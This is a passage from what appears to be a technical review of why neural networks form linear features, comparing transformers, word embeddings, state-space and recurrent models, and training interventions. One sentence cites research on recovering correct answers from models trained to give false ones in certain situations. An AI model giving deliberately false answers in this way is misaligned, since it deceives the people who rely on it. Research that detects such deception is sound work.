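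Several of these models also have an output layer much like a language model's. A classifier turns dot products into class probabilities with a softmax, so the log-odds argument applies to its final vector, with classes in place of words. CLIP compares images with captions by dot products. DINO trains one network to match another's predictions, and *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025) describes a change in how DINOv2 normalises those predictions. MAE, which reconstructs pixels instead of choosing among alternatives, has the weakest object signal in the table.

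So the output layer could still explain linear features in models trained without next-token prediction. But the object signal peaked about 78% of the way through DINOv2-Large and 39% of the way through the classifier, and the log-odds argument doesn't cover those layers.

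## Do features become linear without attention?

Some language models have no attention heads, so any linear feature in them must have another cause. If the same feature appears in a transformer, attention isn't necessary for it. Attention could still be one of several causes in the transformer, so this comparison is stronger evidence against attention being the only cause than against it being a partial one.

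### Word embeddings

Word-embedding models such as word2vec give each word one fixed vector and place the months on circles, as Karkada and colleagues proved. The proof relies on the fact that training makes the dot product of two words' vectors approximate

$$M_{ij} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur together, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities. When this value depends only on the interval between two months, the table of values has sines and cosines as its eigenvectors, and these trace the circles.

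The offset theorem similarly yields sines and cosines from dot products that depend only on a difference. Here, though, the dot product is part of the training objective and its dependence on the interval comes from the text, so the mathematics behind the circles doesn't require an attention head.

It also explains why probes can recover places and years. Sines and cosines can approximate a straight line, and ten pairs recover about 94% of the variance in a coordinate spread evenly over its range. Karkada and colleagues found that, in vectors trained on Wikipedia, each additional wave made the recovered year more accurate. They found similar slow waves across the map of US states in word embeddings and in a large language model.

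The circle doesn't depend on sentences that mention two months. When Karkada and colleagues deleted all month-month entries from a table for 25,000 words, the remaining entries still placed the months in order around a circle. They left out "May" because it has other meanings. Seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" carry the same information, and a handful of them was enough to recover the circle.

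In a transformer, the arrangement becomes more circular from layer to layer when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month. The theory doesn't cover this change, so attention may contribute to it by bringing in the context.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries. It derives the spherical arrangement that researchers had already found in large language models' representations of celestial objects.

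### Number tokens with and without attention

The best-controlled comparison comes from Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*. They trained several kinds of model on the same 10 billion tokens of web text, in which each integer from 0 to 999 has its own token. They then used a linear probe to identify a number's last digit from its embedding, with scores scaled so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Muon and AdamW are two methods of updating the weights.

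| Model | Score with Muon | Score with AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet (recurrent) | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 (state-space) | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM (older recurrent network) | Not reported | Near 0 |

Two word-embedding methods, word2vec and a method based directly on co-occurrence counts, scored 29.3 and 27.1.

With AdamW, Mamba-2 did better than the transformer. The LSTM failed to learn the feature, but adding residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer, helped it do so. Its failure may therefore not be due to its lack of attention.

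Every model's number embeddings contained waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and so did the raw frequencies of the number tokens. The LSTM's waves were stronger than the transformer's, but a probe couldn't separate the LSTM's embeddings by last digit, because numbers with the same last digit varied too much in other ways. Periodic structure in embeddings is therefore weak evidence that a model can use it.

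Fu and colleagues also changed the transformer's training data. When each sequence contained at most one number, no head could compare two numbers, yet the probe still scored 45 for the last digit and 86 for odd versus even. Allowing eight numbers per sequence raised the last-digit score to 77. The increase might come from comparisons between numbers or from the additional co-occurrence statistics.

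Attention isn't sufficient either. Transformers learned last digits almost perfectly when trained to add numbers of up to nine digits, which take several tokens, but stayed near chance when every number was a single token, even though they had attention heads in both cases. Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to the output. In the multi-token sums, each output token is a sum modulo 1,000, apart from the carry, and these models use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. The transformers trained on text have the same architecture, so the output layer may have shaped their number vectors too.

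### A query-key product in state-space models

Mamba-2 has no attention heads, but it is an imperfect control. A state-space model keeps a memory of fixed size, $h_t$, which it updates at every token. For one input channel with value $x_t$, the update and the output are

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

*Lost in State Space* (2026) describes the second step as a projection of the memory that depends on the data. Starting from an empty memory and substituting repeatedly gives

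$$y_t = \sum_{j \le t} \left(C_t A_t A_{t-1}\cdots A_{j+1} B_j\right) x_j$$

$C_t$ depends on the current token and $B_j$ on an earlier one. Their product determines how much of the earlier token reaches the output, so it works much like a query-key score without softmax. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that RWKV, another recurrent model, uses a recurrence based on linear attention. If the product in a query-key score favours linear features, the product in these models might favour them too.

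Pretrained state-space models contain about as much linear structure as transformers in the tests so far. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) compared Mamba, a state-space model, with Pythia, a transformer of the same size, on 26 factual relations in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*. For each relation, they tested whether one linear map plus a constant could turn the vector for a subject, such as a country, into a vector that predicts the answer, such as its capital. The map's prediction matched the model's own answer more than half the time for 10 relations in Mamba and 11 in Pythia.

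They also found that the part of Mamba that moves information between tokens affected factual recall mainly in later layers, at the last token of the prompt, much as attention does in GPT models. This similarity is another reason not to assume that Mamba is free of attention-like demands.

Older recurrent networks are cleaner controls because they have no separate queries and keys. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports on plain recurrent networks and LSTMs trained on sequences generated by five independent hidden processes. Linear regression recovered all five processes from both types of network. In a plain network with 32 coordinates, about 10 dimensions held 95% of the variance, as expected if each process had its own subspace. Representing every combination of the processes separately would have taken 136 dimensions. With 64 coordinates, the network used about 16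 dimensions, so its tendency toward the most compact arrangement was weaker than the transformer's.

### Positions stored by magnitude

Recurrent networks can also store features in a form that no linear probe can read. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained networks with gated recurrent units (GRUs) to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and repeat them in order.

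The smallest networks gave each token a direction and each position a scale. A simplified state for the sequence "a b c" would be

$$h = e_a + 0.1\,e_b + 0.01\,e_c$$

The output layer picks "a", which has the largest component. The network then receives "a" as its next input and subtracts it from the state, which leaves "b" with the largest component. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off each token to reach the next.

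An attention head couldn't look up the second token in such a state. If the token vectors are perpendicular, a query for "b" gives a score of 1 when "b" comes first and only 0.1 when it comes second. Other queries have the same problem, because any query that gives "b" a higher score than "c" in second place gives "b" an even higher score in first place.

Csordás and colleagues tested which networks stored positions this way by editing the states and checking whether the network repeated the altered sequence. One edit replaced a separate linear subspace for each position, and the other changed a token at the scale learned for its position.

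| Coordinates in the state | Success of the subspace edit | Success of the scale edit |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 94% |

The largest networks learned linear subspaces without attention. Networks with 128 or 256 coordinates partly used subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens. The smallest networks had too few coordinates to give nearly 300 combinations of token and position their own directions, whereas the onion needs only 30 directions. The scale edit also works in large networks, probably because their gates close in order as the sequence goes on, and the edit can imitate this.

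Small networks that didn't receive their own outputs as inputs learned linear subspaces instead of onion representations, because they couldn't remove each item from the stored sequence after producing it. How the networks stored the sequence therefore depended on how they would read it later. This supports the general idea behind the functional-use explanation, but a recurrent decoder read the sequence here, not an attention head.

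### How often facts appear in training

One rival explanation is that a relation becomes linear when a model sees it often enough. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied 24 factual relations, such as the one between a country and its largest city. They counted how often each subject and its answer appeared together in the training data of OLMo models. They then fitted the same kind of linear map as in the Mamba experiment and used it to edit the subject's vector so that the model would give a different answer.

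The edit's success rate correlated at 0.82 with the number of joint appearances. It was typically above 90% once the pairs in a relation had appeared together an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. For the OLMo models, it made little difference whether the pairs reached this average early or late in training.

If frequency determines how linear a relation is, two equally common relations should be about equally linear whether or not any head reads them. Rare relations give this explanation some support. Stars and their constellations had appeared together only about 21 times on average in training. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but the edit worked only 44% of the time, so the model evidently used the relation without a good linear map for it.

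However, a model also has more chances to learn to use a common relation, so the effects of frequency and use are hard to separate. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that linear structure and accuracy are similarly hard to separate. Their test also measures whether a computation across many layers is nearly linear, not whether the feature's values lie along a line at one layer.

### Alignment during learning

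Another explanation is based on how gradient descent changes a network's vectors. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, consider objects with two properties, shape and colour. They measure the cosine similarity, $\alpha$, between the direction from red circle to red square and the direction from blue circle to blue square. When $\alpha = 1$, shape has the same direction whatever the colour.

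For a linear network with one hidden layer, they solve the whole course of training exactly. The final value is

$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}$$

Here $\nu_x$ compares how strongly the inputs vary with the combination of shape and colour to how strongly they vary with shape alone, and $\nu_y$ does the same for the training targets. If $\nu_x = 0.25$ and $\nu_y = 0.04$, the similarity is 0.60 in the inputs, 0.92 in the targets and 0.82 in the trained network. Six hidden layers would raise the last layer's similarity to 0.90, because greater depth brings it closer to the targets' value.

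Starting from smaller weights brings $\alpha$ closer to 1 during training, and $\alpha$ can stay there for a long time before settling at its final value. Small image networks showed the predicted effects of depth and starting weights, although these networks don't meet the theory's assumptions.

This account predicts that concepts will be represented linearly even where no attention head reads them. It still depends on a linear readout, through which the network learns its targets. It also covers only yes-or-no concepts, so it can't explain why months lie on a circle or why counts lie on a rippled curve.

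Yang and colleagues' theory makes the unexpected prediction that the nonlinear function in an MLP layer can't improve a positive alignment and usually weakens it. They prove this for two common kinds of function. In Gemma 4, they tested 18 language pairs, such as English and Spanish, by replacing the nonlinear function in a single MLP layer with one that returns its input unchanged. The alignment just after that layer improved for all 18 pairs.

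### Feed-forward readers

MLP layers could still favour linear features as inputs, because a neuron can pick one out in a single step, just as an attention head with a fixed query can.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* calculates how many more coordinates linear reading requires. If at most $k$ of $m$ possible features are active at once, a nonlinear reader can recover them from a number of coordinates proportional to $k\log(m/k)$, but linear readers need roughly $k^2\log m$. Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the first number and quadruples the second. Readers that add a constant and apply a nonlinear function, as neurons do, also need the larger number.

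Keeping features linearly readable reduces a model's capacity, so some later part of the model probably benefits from it. We can't tell from the calculation whether that part is a neuron, an attention head or the unembedding.

Feed-forward layers don't strictly require linear features either, because several neurons together can read a feature that a single neuron can't. This happens in the division model in which Saurez and colleagues replaced the unembedding with an MLP. An MLP layer also processes only one token at a time, so it creates no direct pressure to align a count at one token with a line width stored at another.

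### Blocking the training signal through attention

A more direct test keeps attention but prevents it from influencing what earlier tokens store. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) did this in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, using myopic training. Tokens can still attend to earlier ones, but errors in predicting later tokens no longer change the earlier tokens' keys and values.

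In small transformers trained on children's stories, blocking the training signal from later heads raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, but linear probes recovered parts of speech and grammatical roles about as well as before. These features evidently don't need that signal. However, this myopic training doesn't remove all of attention's influence, because the model still learns a query for each token that helps predict the next one.

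Rofin and colleagues also found a task that myopic models couldn't learn because it requires the blocked signal. The task was to find which tokens most often followed "A". The solution uses one layer to mark each token that comes after an "A" and a second layer to attend to the marked tokens. The requirements of a later head do help create a linear feature here, but the feature is a yes-or-no mark, so it is no evidence about lines and circles.

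### Othello, truth, place and time

For many well-known linear features, such as the board state in an Othello model, no one has identified an attention head that relies on them. Rofin and colleagues divided the board's squares into those that affect which moves are legal next and those that don't, then estimated how different training signals had influenced each group.

| Source of the training signal | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
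|---|---|---|
| The token's own prediction | 2.9 to 12.4 | −4.7 to 2.7 |
| Later tokens that attend to it | −2.0 to 0.7 | 0.6 to 3.1 |
| Other paths, through shared weights | 4.8 to 12.5 | 2.9 to 9.9 |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and a positive value means the signal helped the feature develop. Later attention had a clear influence only on the squares that weren't needed for the next move, and even there its influence appeared smaller than shared weights' influence. Because a transformer applies the same weights at every position, it can learn to track a square at moves where the square matters and then track it at other moves too.

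The signal from later tokens also includes both keys and values, so it doesn't show whether heads use the board to choose where to attend or simply copy information about it. An MLP layer could compute the next move from the current token's vector, which already contains the whole board.

It is harder to identify which part of a model reads truth features. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists truthfulness and honesty as linear in LLaMA-2 models of three sizes. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested methods for steering recurrent models and for recovering correct answers from models trained to give false ones in certain situations. Most of the methods worked on recurrent models, including Mamba and RWKV. If steering along a truth direction changes an answer, some later part of the model depends on that direction, but that part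 could be an MLP layer or the unembedding.

Place and time are also linearly decodable in LLaMA-2 and Pythia, where probe accuracy levels off about halfway through the network. They are linearly decodable from word embeddings too, so co-occurrence is enough to explain this. Attention heads may still use latitude or dates in particular tasks, but probing can't establish whether they do.

If $W_K f = 0$, where $f$ is the direction that carries a feature, changing the feature has no effect on the keys in a head's query-key score, even if a probe can read the feature well. In a model with 4,096 coordinates and a head dimension of 128, the directions with no effect on a head's keys span at least 3,968 dimensions. A random direction has on average about 3% of its squared length in the subspace that does affect the keys, so some overlap with that subspace doesn't prove that the head uses the feature.

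Even a feature that changes the keys may not affect attention. If the feature is equally strong in every candidate token, it shifts all their scores by the same amount, and softmax cancels the shift. To show that a head uses a feature, one has to edit the feature in the queries or keys alone and check whether attention changes, as researchers did with Llama's noun categories.

### Where the explanations disagree

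All the explanations are compatible with linearly decodable features, so finding another such feature rarely supports one explanation over the others. They make different predictions about what happens when no attention head needs the feature, and about the exact shape of its values.

| Feature | Where the explanations agree | Where they differ | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | A circle is possible | Co-occurrence predicts a circle even if no head compares months | Word embeddings form one |
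| Places and years | A probe can read them | Co-occurrence also predicts the waves | The waves appear with and without attention |
| Last digit of a number | A probe can read it | Only the query-key account ties it to comparisons between numbers | It weakens but survives without them |
| Factual relations | Common ones tend to be linear | Frequency predicts that rare ones won't be, even if the model uses them | Star constellations fit the frequency account |
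| Parts of speech | A probe can read them | If later heads cause the linearity, blocking their signal should weaken it | Blocking has little effect |
| Othello squares not needed for the next move | They may be present | Later attention and shared weights can each explain them | Both contribute, shared weights probably more |
| Mark for a later head | A single direction is enough | Only attention's needs explain why the model learns it | Myopic models can't learn the task |
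| Character counts | A rippled curve | Packing explains the ripples, while matching at an offset requires a linear map that shifts the curve | Haiku's curve has both properties |

Learning dynamics has no separate row because it predicts how well a concept's directions agree, not what shape an ordered quantity takes. Character counts remain the most useful case for studying shape. Myopic training on text with varying line widths would stop later heads from influencing how the width is stored at each newline. If the widths still lay on a curve that a single matrix could shift, the heads that later read them as keys couldn't be the reason.
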